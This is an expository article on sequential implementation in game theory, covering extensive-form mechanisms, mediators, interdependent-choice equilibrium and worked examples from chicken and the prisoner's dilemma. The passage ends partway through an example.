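# Sequential implementation: which outcome distributions can be reached by sequential play

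## What it means for sequential play to reach a distribution

Sequential implementation is a topic in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people choose. Each player takes one action, and the payoff to each player from every combination of actions is given. The topic concerns which outcomes are possible, depending on the order in which the players act and what each learns before acting.

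In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff, and the second is player 2's.

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
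| Player 1 goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose someone can decide who moves first and what the other driver learns before he moves. If player 1 moves first and player 2 sees his move, player 2 will go straight if player 1 swerved (getting 7 rather than 6) and swerve if player 1 went straight (getting 2 rather than 0). Player 1 can work this out, so he goes straight and gets 7. If the order is reversed, player 2 gets 7. If the second mover sees nothing, the game is equivalent to one in which the drivers choose simultaneously. Many intermediate arrangements are also possible, such as tossing a coin for the order and hiding the result from both drivers, or letting the second driver see the first move only some of the time.

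Each arrangement, together with how the drivers behave in it, gives a probability to each of the four cells. A cell is an *action profile*, one action for each player, so the four probabilities form a distribution over action profiles. For example, one distribution has both drivers swerve for certain, and another puts probability one third on every cell except the crash. The desired distribution is called the *target distribution*, and the problem is whether some order of moves and some rule about information will lead self-interested drivers to produce it. The drivers cannot sign binding contracts, pay each other or let someone else drive. Each driver chooses freely from his full set of actions, once, and cannot take the choice back. A sequential game built on the payoff table under these restrictions is an *extensive-form mechanism*.

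### Tables, trees and information

The payoff table is a game in *strategic form*, which specifies the players, actions and payoffs but not the timing. A *game tree*, or game in extensive form, adds the timing. Each branching point belongs to a player or to chance, each branch is a possible move, and each end has payoffs. When player 1 drives first, the tree starts with his two moves. Each leads to a branching point for player 2, and the tree's four ends match the four cells of the table.

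Trees also show what players don't know when they move. An *information set* is a group of decision points that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. If player 2 cannot see what player 1 did, his two decision points form one information set, and he has to make the same choice at both.

The points in an information set need not come at the same stage of the game, and much of the subject depends on this. *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (Salcedo 2012) gives an example in which two arrested suspects hire a lawyer who sits in on every negotiation with the prosecutor. The lawyer has standing instructions to recommend silence to whichever suspect is deciding, unless the other has already confessed, in which case he recommends confession. He tells them nothing else. A suspect who hears "stay silent" may be deciding first, or he may be deciding second, after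 his accomplice kept quiet. He cannot tell which, so both situations belong to the same information set.

Players must remember what they knew and did earlier in the game. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) gives the usual formal definition of this condition, *perfect recall*: any two histories that a player cannot tell apart must contain the same sequence of his own earlier information sets and moves. For example, a suspect who is unsure whether his accomplice has spoken must still know whether he has spoken himself.

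A *strategy* is a complete plan, with a choice for every information set the player might face, including those that nobody expects to arise. In the tree where player 2 sees player 1's move, player 2 has four pure strategies (strategies without randomizing): always swerve, always go straight, copy player 1, or do the opposite.

### Equilibrium with and without a mediator

A *Nash equilibrium* is a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing his own while the others keep theirs. When the drivers choose simultaneously, there are two Nash equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In a third, each driver independently swerves with probability 2/3. Swerving then yields 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3, and going straight yields 7 × 2/3 = 14/3, so neither driver has a reason to change. In this equilibrium, the drivers crash one time in nine.

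A *mediator*, a neutral party with no payoffs of his own, can correlate the two drivers' choices by giving them private recommendations. A *correlated equilibrium* is a distribution of recommendations, given before simultaneous play, that every player wants to follow. In Aumann's example, the mediator draws one of the three cells without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only his own part. A driver who hears "go straight" knows that the other has heard "swerve", so he obeys and gets 7 rather than 6. A driver who hears "swerve" thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so he gets (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average if he obeys and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 if he doesn't. Overall, each driver gets 5 on average, and no lottery over the three Nash equilibria can give both of them that much.

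People behave roughly this way in the laboratory, though far from perfectly. *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'* (Forges and Ray, 2024) reviews an experiment by Duffy and Feltovich in which subjects played a version of chicken. They followed about 75% of recommendations when these formed a correlated equilibrium and about 53% when they did not.

In a correlated equilibrium, the mediator makes all his recommendations before anyone acts. In sequential play, he can also set the order of moves, see what the early movers did, and base his later recommendations on that, as the lawyer does. Salcedo compares this to Henry Kissinger's shuttle diplomacy.

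### Choices that nobody expects to make

In the earlier tree, where player 1 drives first in full view, suppose player 2 plans to go straight whatever player 1 does. Player 1's best reply is to swerve, which yields 2 rather than 0. Player 2 then gets 7, his highest payoff in the table, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

Player 2's decision point after a swerve is *on path*, meaning that play reaches it with positive probability when everyone follows the equilibrium. His decision point after player 1 has gone straight is *off path*, meaning that play reaches it only after a deviation. The equilibrium depends on his plan to crash at the off-path point, for a payoff of 0, even though swerving would give him 2. Nash equilibrium permits this plan because a choice at a point that play never reaches does not affect his payoff.

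*Sequential rationality* rules it out by requiring each choice to be optimal at its information set, given the player's beliefs there and what others will do later. A *credible threat* is a punishment that meets this requirement, and player 2's threat to crash does not. The drivers can still reach the cell in which player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight, without any empty threats, if player 2 moves first and player 1 sees the move. A target can be reached if some tree supports it, so showing that one particular tree fails does not rule the target out.

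A player at an information set with several decision points needs *beliefs*, which are probabilities over those points, to tell which choice is best. On path, these come from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence. If a fair coin decides which suspect the prosecutor approaches first, and both are expected to stay silent, a suspect who hears "stay silent" assigns probability one half to being first.

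The formula is undefined off path. Suppose player 1 has a third action, turning back, and player 2 hears a bell whenever player 1 does anything other than swerve. If player 1's strategy is to swerve for certain, the bell has probability zero, and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. Player 2 still needs a belief about which action player 1 took, because he would want to swerve if player 1 is coming straight at him and may prefer to carry on if the road is clear.

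*Sequential equilibrium*, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, handles this with small mistakes, called trembles. It consists of strategies that are sequentially rational and beliefs that are the limit of what Bayes' rule gives when every move has positive probability and the probabilities of error shrink to zero. Suppose player 1 goes straight by mistake with probability ε and turns back by mistake with probability ε². On hearing the bell, player 2 should then give probability ε/(ε + ε²) = 1/(1 + ε) to "straight", which tends to one as ε shrinks. Swapping the two error rates makes it tend to zero. The definition leaves the relative rates of error free, so player 2 may hold any belief in this example. But he must share that belief with anyone else who has heard the same bell and knows nothing more, because all beliefs have to come from the same sequence of trembles.

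It also matters who can make mistakes. In *Sequential Equilibria in Games with Communication*, the mediator never errs, so a player who gets an unexpected message must conclude that another player has deviated. Roger Myerson's 1986 paper, which founded much of this literature, lets the mediator make mistakes too. A player can then attribute an unexpected message to the mediator's mistake. This widens the range of beliefs the player can hold, so more punishments can be justified.

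*Perfect Bayesian equilibrium* keeps sequential rationality but drops the trembles, and directly requires beliefs to follow Bayes' rule wherever the rule gives an answer. If player 2 gives even odds to "straight" and "turned back" when the bell rings, and then hears an engine that he would hear only if player 1 were still coming, he must update those odds by Bayes' rule. Definitions differ on when the rule applies. The *Supplement to “Sequential Information Design”* (Doval and Ely, 2020) defines conditional probabilities over complete strategy profiles, even for events of probability zero, and links them by the chain rule, under which the probability of A given C is the probability of A given B times that of B given C, when A lies within B and B within C. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) places perfect Bayesian equilibrium between sequential equilibrium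 and weak sequential equilibrium, a looser notion that can allow behaviour as unreasonable as the threat to crash.

### Some equilibrium, or every equilibrium

A game can have several equilibria, so "this game produces the target" is ambiguous. Simultaneous chicken has three equilibria. In one, player 1 goes straight and player 2 swerves, but the rules don't prevent the players from ending up in one of the other two.

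A target is *Nash implementable* if some Nash equilibrium of some extensive-form mechanism produces it, and *sequentially implementable* if some sequential equilibrium of some extensive-form mechanism does. Salcedo uses "implementable" in this sense. Much of the older literature on mechanism design, the design of rules that lead to desired outcomes, uses the word for something stronger. In *Legitimacy of collective decisions* (2023), for instance, a mechanism implements a goal only if every equilibrium leads to a desired outcome and every desired outcome comes from some equilibrium. The requirement that all equilibria hit the target is called *full implementation*. Most of what follows requires only that some equilibrium does. This is enough if the designer can also tell the players which equilibrium to expect, but a designer who fears they will settle on a different one needs a stronger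 guarantee.

### A designer's question and an analyst's

*Sequential Information Design* (Doval and Ely, 2020) describes two people who might want to know which distributions are possible. A designer has the payoff table and can choose the rest of the game, as the suspects do when they brief their lawyer. An analyst knows the payoffs but not the rules under which people played. An insurer is in this position if it has years of accident records from the narrow road but doesn't know which driver usually saw the other first. If the recorded frequencies lie outside the set of implementable distributions, no assumption about timing and visibility can reconcile them with equilibrium play, so either the insurer has the payoffs wrong or the drivers were not playing an equilibrium.

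The mediator is a figure of speech for the analyst but a real person for the designer, who has to worry about whether the mediator can control the timing and see every action. Forges and Ray make a similar point about a related concept for games with private information, where the mediator's knowledge can stand in for whatever the players might have known. Aumann likewise took the standpoint of an outside observer, whose uncertainty includes the players' own choices.

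The designer and the analyst face the same mathematical problem, but a large set of implementable distributions gives the designer many options while leaving the analyst with weak predictions. The analyst also has less reason to insist on full implementation, since he wants to know what could have happened, and one equilibrium is enough to show that a distribution was possible.

### Where the question comes from

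*Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) began this line of work by letting players base their choices on random events that they observe privately and that may be correlated. Aumann's 1987 paper derived correlated equilibrium from the assumption that players share a common prior and that it is common knowledge that each maximizes his expected payoff given his information. In 1986, Françoise Forges and Roger Myerson had separately extended the idea to games with several stages, where players can receive signals as the game goes on and, in Myerson's version, report to a mediator who answers with recommendations. The order of moves in those games was fixed in advance. Kiyoshi Nishihara's 1997 result depends on uncertainty about the order. In his prisoner's dilemma, which can have any number of players, nobody knows his place in the queue, but everybody can recognize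 an earlier defection. Salcedo, in a paper first circulated in 2012 and revised in 2013, generalized that example to arbitrary finite payoff tables, with both timing and information open to design, and called the resulting concept *interdependent-choice equilibrium*. Doval and Ely added uncertain payoffs and private information in 2020. They called their concept *coordinated equilibrium*, and learned while revising the paper in December 2019 that Salcedo's early version had already used the name.

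## Fixing which sequential games are allowed

A designer who is allowed to build more kinds of game can reach more targets, so he has to know which games are allowed before he tests whether a target can be reached. In the prisoner's dilemma below, C stands for cooperating (staying silent) and D for defecting (confessing).

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1: C | 5, 5 | −10, 10 |
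| Player 1: D | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

If the suspects could sign an enforceable contract to stay silent, they would get 5 each. If they choose simultaneously and without a contract, each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and get 0. Extensive-form mechanisms lie between these two cases. Exactly where they lie matters, because several rules that look harmless work like contracts.

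### When a move counts as an action

Salcedo's definition amounts to three conditions. Every end of the game tree corresponds to an action profile. On the path to each end, every player makes a move that is his choice of action. When he makes that move, all his actions are available to him.

Formally, an *outcome homomorphism* is a function τ that assigns an action profile τ(z) to each end z of the tree so that v(z) = u(τ(z)), where v gives the payoffs in the tree and u gives those in the table. Every profile must appear at one or more ends. For example, if a coin decides which driver in the game of chicken moves first, the tree has eight ends, two for each cell of the table.

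The labels let us define when a move is a choice of action. A move *represents* an action if it meets two requirements. First, every end that play can still reach after the move has that action in the player's part of the label. Second, some other move at the same point could have led to an end with a different action in that part of the label. So if player 1 turns the wheel, this represents swerving only if nothing can put him back on course and another move could have led to his not swerving. A player makes at most one such move in any play of the game, because once his action is final, no later move of his can meet the second requirement.

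A decision point is *pivotal* for a player if, for every action in his full set, he has at least one move there that represents it. *Full disclosure of consequences* requires the same moves to represent the same actions at every decision point in an information set. So a player may not know what others have done, but he always knows whether his move settles his own action and, if so, which action it settles.

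Salcedo's extensive-form mechanism is then a finite game with perfect recall and a labelling τ that satisfies full disclosure of consequences. On the path to every end, each player must pass through a pivotal point and make a move there that represents his action in the end's label.

### Waiting and signalling

Salcedo rejects the simpler requirement that each player have one decision point, where his possible moves are his actions, because it would exclude games in which nobody commits to anything.

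For instance, player 1 in the game of chicken might start with three moves: swerve, go straight, or wait. If he waits, player 2 moves in full view, and player 1 then makes his own choice. His first decision point is pivotal, since two of the three moves there represent his two actions. Waiting represents neither of them, and it costs him no options. (It isn't a good idea, though, since the driver who moves first in full view gets his best outcome.)

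A sequential game may also have two moves that represent the same action, where the choice between them affects only what player 2 learns. For example, player 1 might choose whether to sound his horn as he goes straight, when player 2 can hear the horn but cannot see the car.

Salcedo proves that neither feature changes the set of distributions that a designer can reach. Roughly, a mediator can make every choice that does not settle an action. If player 1 plans to wait with probability 1/3, the mediator can instead draw lots and approach him second with probability 1/3. Player 1 then makes fewer decisions and knows less when he makes them, so he has fewer ways to deviate profitably. The theorem covers a broad class of games, and defining the class more narrowly would have meant assuming this result instead of proving it.

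Doval and Ely prove a related result for their own class of games, using perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Any distribution produced by an equilibrium of a permitted game can also be produced by an equilibrium of another permitted game in which chance moves only once, at the start, and players never randomize. Chance draws a complete strategy for each player, with the same probabilities the players used in the original equilibrium, and each player learns his own. He is willing to follow it because a player who randomizes in equilibrium is indifferent among the strategies he mixes.

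### Three ways to break the rules

Doval and Ely call a game *admissible* if it meets three conditions. *No delegation* means only a player's own move determines his action. *Know your action* means he knows which action he is choosing when he makes that move. *No partial commitments* means he cannot rule out some of his actions first and choose among the rest later.

For a known payoff table, these conditions closely match Salcedo's. "No delegation" corresponds to the requirement that each player make a move representing that player's action. "Know your action" corresponds to full disclosure of consequences, and "no partial commitments" corresponds to the requirement that the player make the move at a pivotal point.

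In their supplement, Doval and Ely give three examples to show that none of the conditions is redundant. Each example satisfies two conditions and breaks the third.

The first, based on work by Peters, is the prisoner's dilemma above with delegation. Suppose player 1 can confess, stay silent, or tie his action to player 2's, so that he automatically does whatever player 2 does. Player 2 sees which of the three he picked. If player 1 confessed or stayed silent outright, player 2 confesses. If player 1 tied his action to player 2's, player 2 chooses between both staying silent, for 5, and both confessing, for 0, so he stays silent. Player 1 therefore gets 5 by tying his action, 0 by confessing and −10 by staying silent outright, so he ties his action and both suspects stay silent.

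Here player 1 never makes a move that represents C, because player 2's move settles both actions. A firm that sets its price first and guarantees to match any competitor's price is in much the same position as player 1, and Salcedo mentions such guarantees as a way for cooperation to arise without the usual restrictions.

The example's numbers do not quite prove its point, because an admissible game can reach the same outcome as delegation. Cooperation by delegation requires only that 5 be more than 0. Doval and Ely are right that cooperation in an admissible game requires more, since each player must be likely enough to move first, but at these payoffs choosing the order with a fair coin just meets that requirement. If the payoff for confessing alone is 11 instead of 10, no admissible game can reach cooperation, and delegation still can.

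In the second example, a player doesn't know his own action. Player 1 chooses between A and B, player 2 between D and E, and player 3 between F and G. Each cell lists the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

| | D and F | E and F | D and G | E and G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10, 1, −1 | 2, −2, 0 | 1, −1, 1 | 1, −3, −1 |
| B | 0, −1, 1 | 0, −3, −1 | 0.5, 1, −1 | 0, −2, 0 |

Player 2 always prefers D. Given that, player 3 wants to guess player 1's action, because his best reply to A is G and his best reply to B is F. If player 1 openly chooses A, player 3 replies with G, and player 1 gets 1. If player 1 openly chooses B, he gets 0.

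Now suppose chance tosses a fair coin that nobody sees, and player 1 has an extra move, m, which means A if the coin landed heads and B if it landed tails. The other two players see that he has chosen m, but not whether it means A or B. Player 3 can no longer guess better than at random, and he is willing to pick F half the time. Player 1 then expects (10 + 1 + 0 + 0.5)/4 = 2.875, which is much better than 1, so he chooses m.

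B therefore occurs half the time, although player 1 would never knowingly choose it, since he gets at most 0.5 from B and at least 1 from A. He benefits from being unpredictable, but if he tossed a coin of his own and looked at it, he would play A however it landed, and player 3 would expect this. The move m lets him commit to the coin toss. It represents A at one decision point and B at another in the same information set, so the game violates full disclosure of consequences.

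The third example, which Doval and Ely adapt from Myerson's 1986 paper, is about partial commitment.

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1: T | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1: M | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 0, 0 | 1, 5 |

Suppose player 1 first decides whether to take T or give it up for good. If he takes it, player 2 still picks an action, but it makes no difference. If he gives it up, both players watch a fair coin toss that decides who moves first, and the second mover sees what the first one does. When player 1 goes first, he picks M, player 2 answers with L, and player 1 gets 5. When player 2 goes first, he picks R, and player 1 can do no better than B, which yields 1. Player 1 gives up T because doing so is worth (5 + 1)/2 = 3 to him on average, which is more than the 2 he gets from T.

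In an admissible game, T would still be available at the last step, and player 1 would choose it. He would not follow a recommendation to play B, since B gives him at most 1 and T guarantees him 2. Formally, his final decision point in the restricted game is not pivotal, because none of his moves there represents T. Player 2 gains from the restriction. With the same coin toss but with T available throughout, player 2 would still pick R when moving first, and player 1 would respond with T. Average payoffs would then be 3.5 for player 1 and 1.5 for player 2, instead of 3 each.

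In the second and third examples, a player takes an absolutely dominated action, meaning one whose best possible payoff is below the worst possible payoff of some other action. No threats or rewards can persuade a player to choose such an action knowingly. Delegation is different because cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not absolutely dominated at these payoffs. It is strictly dominated, since confessing is better against each fixed choice by the other suspect, but an admissible game might still produce it.

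Partial commitment doesn't always enlarge the set of possible outcomes. *The Limits of Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier) studies leader-follower games in which the leader can commit to one of several subsets of her actions. If the subsets partition her actions into intervals, her payoff lies between what she would get by moving simultaneously with the follower and by moving first with her action observed. With more general subsets, her payoff can fall below her worst payoff from simultaneous play.

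A version of the same paper, *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022), also considers a designer who leaves the leader all her actions and controls only what the follower learns. The follower learns only that the leader's action lies in a certain subset. In these games, under a suitable refinement of sequential equilibrium, this gives exactly the same pairs of actions as letting the leader commit to the subsets. But that equivalence concerns single pairs of actions, and the game with T, M and B depends on a lottery. Player 1 gives up T because doing so is better for him on average over two branches, although in one of them he would prefer to have T available.

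### Contracts, payments and repetition

Salcedo excludes commitment because economists already know how much it can achieve. If players can write and enforce complete contracts, they can agree on any efficient outcome, which is one form of the Coase theorem. If they play the same game repeatedly and are patient enough, the folk theorems show that they can sustain cooperation by threatening to withdraw it later. He wanted to isolate what players can do in a single interaction when their only help is that one person's choice can depend on another's.

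The labelling of the ends excludes side payments. Suppose each suspect commits to paying the other 11 for staying silent. If only one confesses, he gets 10 − 11 = −1 and the silent one gets −10 + 11 = 1. If both stay silent, the payments cancel and each still gets 5. If both confess, each gets 0. Silence is then best whatever the other does. But the end where only player 1 confesses now has payoffs of −1 and 1 instead of the table's 10 and −10, so no outcome homomorphism exists. Salcedo concedes that payments are much harder to rule out in practice than contracts. He leaves open what happens when players can pay each other voluntarily but cannot sign contracts.

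The definition also prevents the mediator from binding the players or acting for them. Moulin and Vial (1978) let players commit in advance to follow whatever the mediator recommends. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) let players hand their choices over to a mediator, who then follows instructions fixed beforehand. Such a mediator could solve the prisoner's dilemma by staying silent on behalf of both suspects if both sign up, and by confessing for anyone who signs up alone. The suspects' lawyer cannot do this, because each suspect decides for himself. Mechanisms that take messages from the players and then assign an outcome, as many in the older literature do, are excluded for the same reason.

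### Announcements that players can revise

Contracts are clearly commitments, but it's less obvious that a player commits to anything when he makes an announcement and keeps the right to change it.

In one sequential version of the original prisoner's dilemma, player 1 announces C (stay silent) or D (confess), player 2 sees the announcement and makes a final choice, and player 1 may then revise only if player 2 chose D. If player 1 announces C and player 2 chooses D, player 1 switches to D and both get 0. If player 2 chooses C, the announcement stands and both get 5. Player 2 therefore answers C with C, and player 1 announces C. The players need no contract, and player 1 seems to have more freedom than in an ordinary sequential game, where his first move would be final.

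Player 1 cannot revise his announcement when player 2 stays silent, which is when he would most like to, since switching to D would give him 10. His announcement therefore binds him to C if player 2 chooses C. This is the copying game in another form, because player 2's move again determines whether both stay silent or both confess. The announcement does not represent C under Salcedo's definition, because player 1 can still end up confessing after making it.

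Salcedo traces the literature on binding agreements before play to Ehud Kalai's 1981 paper on negotiations and the prisoner's dilemma. Kalai later defined a class of sequential games for a different purpose, and this class also allows commitment, though less obviously. He required only that every player move in every play of the game, and that each player have, for each of his actions, some strategy that guarantees it. The announcement game meets both requirements. For instance, Player 1 can guarantee C by announcing it and never revising. Salcedo uses two small trees to show that these requirements allow conditional commitments of this kind, as well as partial commitments, where a player gives up an action before making his final choice.

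Kalai had good reason to allow a large class of games. He showed that, under certain conditions, the equilibria of a simultaneous game with many players remain approximate equilibria in every game of the class, so a larger class makes his result stronger. Salcedo asks what at least one game in a class can achieve, so including a single game with a hidden commitment can change his answer.

*Revision games*, which Yuichiro Kamada and Michihiro Kandori introduced in 2009, have the same feature. Players prepare actions before a deadline, get chances to change them at random times, and at the deadline carry out whatever they last prepared. A player who sees a rival change course may get a chance to respond, and this can discourage the rival from changing. But preparing an action commits a player to it unless another chance to revise arrives, even if he later prefers a different action.

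Salcedo thinks revision games suit actions that need long preparation, such as building a factory. His own model is for actions that people carry out almost as soon as they choose them. He shows that similar incentives can arise with such actions too, as long as the players don't all choose at exactly the same moment.

### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz's *program equilibrium* (2004) gives players a more powerful kind of conditional commitment. Each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then outputs an action. Suppose both suspects submit a program that outputs C if the two programs are identical and D otherwise. Both programs then output C, and each suspect gets 5. If one of them submits anything else, his opponent's program outputs D, and he gets at most 0. Neither would gain by deviating, even if the payoff for confessing alone were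 a million.

A suspect who submits this program has not yet chosen C or D, because the program's output depends on what the other suspect submits. He doesn't get to choose later either. Once the programs have read each other and his is about to output C, he would gain by stepping in and confessing, but he can't. Like the revisable announcement, this falls outside Salcedo's definition because something other than the player's free choice settles the action when he would want to change it.

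Programs also let each player's action depend on the other's, which cannot happen in a game tree. If player 1's choice influences player 2's, player 1 moved first, so player 2's choice can't have influenced his. Salcedo makes this point against Anatol Rapoport, who argued in 1965 that two identical prisoners should each expect the other's choice to match his own, and should therefore both cooperate. In an extensive-form mechanism, a prisoner can expect this only for the case where he moves first. If he moves second, the other's action is already fixed, and confessing is better.

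Whether to exclude programs depends on who is playing. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* argues that computer systems could be much better at making their internal workings legible to each other and at sophisticated conditional commitment. A designer whose players can do this can use a larger class of games, and may be able to reach a target distribution that no extensive-form mechanism reaches.

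### Agreement about the odds

The players must also agree on the probabilities of chance moves, including the one that decides who goes first. Salcedo shows how much this matters with a variation on the story of the suspects and their lawyer. Both suspects believe that the prosecutor always approaches the more notorious criminal first, and each is certain that he is the more notorious. Each knows that the other disagrees, and neither changes his mind.

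Each suspect then feels sure that he is moving first and that, if he confesses, his accomplice will find out and confess too, but will otherwise stay silent. So both stay silent, however large the gain from confessing alone. One of them is wrong about the order, but he has no reason to notice unless someone tells him who went first.

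## Testing a target when only on-path incentives count

Two suspects who agree on the odds of each move order cannot both be sure of moving first. Each must allow that his accomplice may have already kept quiet and can no longer react, in which case confessing is safe. Whether both stay silent therefore depends on how much a suspect gains by confessing and how likely he is to be first. Salcedo turned this trade-off into a test that applies to any payoff table and any target distribution.

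The test uses Nash equilibrium, so it assumes that players will carry out punishments that are never needed on path. Every sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, so a target that fails the test also fails under sequential equilibrium. However, a target may pass and still depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out.

### The mediated game

The test needs only one kind of sequential game, the *mediated game*. With two players, it runs as follows.

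1. The mediator draws an action profile from the target distribution.
2. He draws the order in which he will visit the players. The odds may depend on the profile.
3. He visits one player in private, recommends that player's part of the profile, and sees what the player does.
4. He then visits the other player. If the player he visited earlier obeyed, he recommends the remaining part of the profile. If that player deviated, he recommends whichever action is worst for the deviator, given what the deviator did.

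Both players know the target distribution, the odds and these rules. During play, each hears only the name of an action. The suspects' lawyer runs a mediated game in which the target is for both to stay silent, the order is random, and if one suspect confesses, the punishment is that the accomplice confesses too.

In larger games, the right punishment depends on which deviation player 1 makes. In the game with actions T, M and B that Doval and Ely adapted from Myerson, player 1 gets 5 from M if player 2 answers with L, and 0 if player 2 answers with R. From B he gets 0 against L and 1 against R. So the mediator punishes M with R and B with L. The mediator cannot punish T, since it gives player 1 a payoff of 2 whatever player 2 does.

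The same recommendation can be part of the target in one case and a punishment in another. Suppose a mediator in the game of chicken uses Aumann's lottery over the three cells without a crash. The mediator sometimes tells a driver to go straight because the lottery came out that way, and would also say it to punish the other driver for going straight. In a Nash equilibrium, a driver who hears this takes the other driver's obedience as given, so the probability that it is a punishment is zero, and he can ignore that possibility when he works out his payoff.

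### What a deviator can expect

Suppose the mediator recommends action x to player 1, who is considering x′ instead. Player 1 doesn't know which of two cases he is in.

If player 1 deviates to x′ when moving first, the mediator will see it and player 2 will punish it. Player 1 then gets w₁(x′), his lowest payoff from x′ across all of player 2's actions. If he deviates when moving second, player 2 has already taken some action y from the target profile, so player 1 gets u₁(x′, y), his ordinary payoff from the table.

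The probabilities of the two cases depend on the target and on the order. Let m₁(x, y) be the probability that the mediator draws the profile (x, y) and visits player 1 first, and let m₂(x, y) be the probability that he draws (x, y) and visits player 2 first. Together they make up the target probability of (x, y). Player 1 is willing to follow the recommendation x rather than switch to x′ if

Σ [m₁(x, y) + m₂(x, y)] · u₁(x, y) ≥ Σ [m₁(x, y) · w₁(x′) + m₂(x, y) · u₁(x′, y)],

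where each sum runs over all the actions y of player 2. The left side is what player 1 gets by obeying, and the right side is what he gets by switching. (Strictly, both sides should be divided by the probability that he hears x, but this makes no difference to the comparison.) Player 2 has a matching set of inequalities.

A target is an *interdependent-choice equilibrium* if the mediator can choose the odds of each order of play so that all these inequalities hold for both players, for every recommended action and every action they might switch to. Checking one switch at a time is enough because each player acts only once, so what he does after one recommendation does not affect his payoff after another. Randomizing between two switches cannot help him either if neither is profitable by itself.

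### Solving the inequalities

Moving everything to the left gives

Σ { m₁(x, y) · [u₁(x, y) − w₁(x′)] + m₂(x, y) · [u₁(x, y) − u₁(x′, y)] } ≥ 0.

The expressions in square brackets are numbers taken from the payoff table. The only unknowns are the weights m₁ and m₂, which enter linearly. They cannot be negative, and for each profile they must add up to the target probability. Finding weights that satisfy all these constraints is a *linear programme*, which standard software solves quickly. If each of two players has ten actions, there are 200 weights and 180 incentive inequalities, which is small for a linear programme.

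The joint weights are most useful to a designer who has not settled on a target. Suppose he wants the highest possible sum of payoffs. He drops the requirement that the weights match a particular target, keeps the requirement that they add up to one, and uses software to find the weights that maximize total payoffs. His inequalities and his objective are both linear in the joint weights. If he instead treated the probability of each profile and the odds for the order as separate unknowns, the inequalities would contain products of the two.

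In the game with T, M and B, the inequalities rule out B. Suppose player 1 is told to play B and considers T. He gets 0 or 1 from B, depending on player 2's action, but would get 2 from T whatever player 2 does and in either position. The numbers in square brackets are therefore −2 when player 2 plays L and −1 when player 2 plays R. Since the weights on these numbers cannot be negative, the weighted sum can reach zero only if every weight is zero. So B has probability zero in every interdependent-choice equilibrium.

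The set of interdependent-choice equilibria is never empty, since it contains every Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. It is also convex, meaning that any lottery over two of its members is another member. A mediator could hold that lottery in public and then run the mediated game it selects, and the players' incentives within each game would not change. The set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners.

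### Certain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

Each suspect gets g if both stay silent and b if both confess. If only one confesses, that suspect gets the temptation payoff G and the other gets the sucker's payoff B, where G > g > b > B. The target is that both stay silent with probability 1.

A suspect who obeys gets g. If he confesses, he gets b when he is first, because his accomplice then confesses too, and G when he is second, because his accomplice has already kept quiet. When a fair coin decides the order, he obeys if g ≥ (b + G)/2, which is the same as

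G − g ≤ g − b.

The gain from confessing safely must be no larger than the loss from provoking a confession. With g = 3, b = 1, G = 4 and B = 0, the gain is 1 and the loss is 2. A suspect gets (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 on average by confessing and 3 by staying silent, so he stays silent.

The sucker's payoff B does not appear in the condition because no suspect stays silent alone on path, and a suspect who deviates does so by confessing, which never gives him B.

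The coin need not be fair. Let p be the probability that player 1 is first, and give each player his own payoffs. Player 1 obeys if p(g₁ − b₁) ≥ (1 − p)(G₁ − g₁), and player 2 obeys if (1 − p)(g₂ − b₂) ≥ p(G₂ − g₂). Doval and Ely state the same two conditions in their supplement. Now let r₁ = (G₁ − g₁)/(g₁ − b₁) be player 1's gain divided by his loss, and define r₂ in the same way for player 2. The conditions become

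r₁ ≤ p/(1 − p) ≤ 1/r₂.

A suitable p exists exactly when r₁ is no greater than 1/r₂, so the product r₁r₂ must be at most 1.

This can hold even when one suspect is too tempted to cooperate under a fair coin. Suppose both get 5 from mutual silence and 0 from mutual confession, but confessing alone is worth 14 to player 1 and only 7 to player 2. Under a fair coin, player 1 expects 7 from confessing, so he confesses. His ratio is 9/5 and player 2's is 2/5, and their product is 18/25, so some other order should work. The threat of punishment restrains a suspect when he goes first, so the mediator puts player 1, the more tempted one, first with probability 2/3. Player 1 then expects 14/3 from confessing, which is just under 5. Player 2 is second with probability 2/3, so he also expects 14/3 from confessing.

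Equivalently, each suspect needs at least a (G − g)/(G − b) chance of being first, and the two suspects' minimums cannot add up to more than one. The table gives the minimum for three versions of the game in which both suspects have the same payoffs.

| G, g and b | Gain G − g | Loss g − b | Minimum chance of being first | Values of p that work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, 3 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
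| 10, 5 and 0 | 5 | 5 | 1/2 | only 1/2 |
| 11, 5 and 0 | 6 | 5 | 6/11 | none |

The middle row is Doval and Ely's example. Their payoffs of 5, 10, −10 and 0 allow cooperation with certainty only if each suspect is first with probability exactly one half. Even then, a suspect gets 5 on average whether he stays silent or confesses, so he gains nothing by obeying. If he thought his chance of being first was 49%, he would confess. With payoffs of 4, 3 and 1, the mediator has plenty of room for error.

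### When cooperation is not certain

The same inequalities apply to targets with several profiles. In the earlier example of the suspects with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, suppose the target is that both stay silent with probability 0.8, and that only player 1 confesses or only player 2 confesses with probability 0.1 each. A fair coin decides the order.

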